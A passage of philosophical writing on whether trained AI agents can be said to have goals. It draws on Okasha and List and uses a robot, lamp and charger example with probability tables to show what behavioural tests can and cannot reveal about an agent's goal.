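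Attributing a single goal to an agent works badly when its behaviour doesn't all serve one purpose. For example, the liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass every evening and stay there, where a sheep is more likely to eat them both. This behaviour serves the fluke's survival, though most of what the ant does serves its own. A biologist who assumed that the ant had a single purpose would not understand what it was doing. Similarly, speaking of "the agent's goal" can mislead us about a network whose parts promote different outcomes, even if we mean the phrase only as shorthand.

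Okasha is more sceptical about the wider class of processes that biologists have called goal-directed, which includes migration, wound healing and the growth of a tadpole into a frog. These work in very different ways and may have little in common except that they all seem purposeful to us. Psychologists have found that people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none. Okasha thinks goal-directedness could still be an objective feature of these processes if they all involved inner representations of their end states, but that otherwise we may be projecting it onto them.

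The same bias could affect how people describe trained agents, especially ones that look like characters in a video game. It gives us a reason to compare every proposed goal with a plainer description of the behaviour, but it does not show that the proposed goal is wrong.

### Explanation as evidence of a goal

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, suggests a way to keep Dennett's method without defining goals by how useful it is to attribute them. If we can explain a system well only by treating it as an agent, List takes this as evidence that it really is one, but not as what makes it one. Physicists similarly take gravity to be real, rather than just a helpful way of talking, because it explains how things move.

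List argues that a correct description at one level does not make a description at another level incorrect. This is a reply to the objection that a trained network is just a mechanism, and that we speak of its goals only because the mechanism is too complicated for us to follow. We can describe a person who votes by raising an arm in terms of neurons, but the intention to vote makes the difference to whether the arm goes up. If the person had not intended to vote, the arm would have stayed down, and with the same intention it would have gone up in many slightly different brain states.

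List's argument is persuasive where talk of goals explains something that simpler descriptions do not, which may not be the case in CoinRun. The argument also concerns whether a system is an agent at all, so it is less help in identifying a particular goal. Explaining the evidence supports a hypothesis only if rival hypotheses explain it less well. Gravity has no rival that explains the same motions as neatly, but the hypothesis that the system wants the charger explains its behavior during training as neatly as the hypothesis that it wants the lamp.

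### What reliance alone can establish

Whatever goals are, we can find out whether the robot relies on the lamp by moving the lamp and seeing whether the robot turns round. To see what this tells us about its goal, suppose that before the test we gave these probabilities to four possibilities:

| Possibility | Before the test | After the robot turns round |
|---|---|---|
| It wants to be under the lamp | 20% | 25% |
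| It uses the lamp to find the charger | 40% | 50% |
| It has a reflex of walking towards light | 20% | 25% |
| It ignores the lamp | 20% | 0% |

The test makes it more probable that the robot's goal is to be under the lamp, but only by ruling out that the robot ignores the lamp. It is still twice as likely that the robot is using the lamp as a cue, because both possibilities predicted the same result, and repeating the test would not change that ratio.

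What the result makes true, and what it leaves open, depends on which account of goals is correct:

| View of goals | What reliance makes true | What it makes more probable | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful fictions | Nothing about goals | Talking about a goal will be helpful | Which goal is most helpful to talk about |
| Real patterns | The robot's movements follow a pattern that involves the lamp | A goal is part of that pattern | Whether the goal is the lamp or the charger |
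| Whatever explains behaviour well | Nothing about goals, since a reflex explains the result equally well | The best explanation includes a goal | Which goal, if any, explains behaviour in new situations |
| States that need inner representations | Some state inside the robot carries information about the lamp | The robot represents the lamp as its destination | Whether it represents any destination |
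| Relative to an observer's framework | Nothing about goals apart from a framework | A framework that includes the lamp will predict well | Which framework to use |

Failing to find reliance can tell us more than finding it, because responding to a lamp's position is necessary but not sufficient for wanting to be under the lamp. If the robot can see the lamp, has no other way to learn where it is, and still walks the same way wherever we put it, being under the lamp is probably not its goal on any of these views on which it can have a goal.
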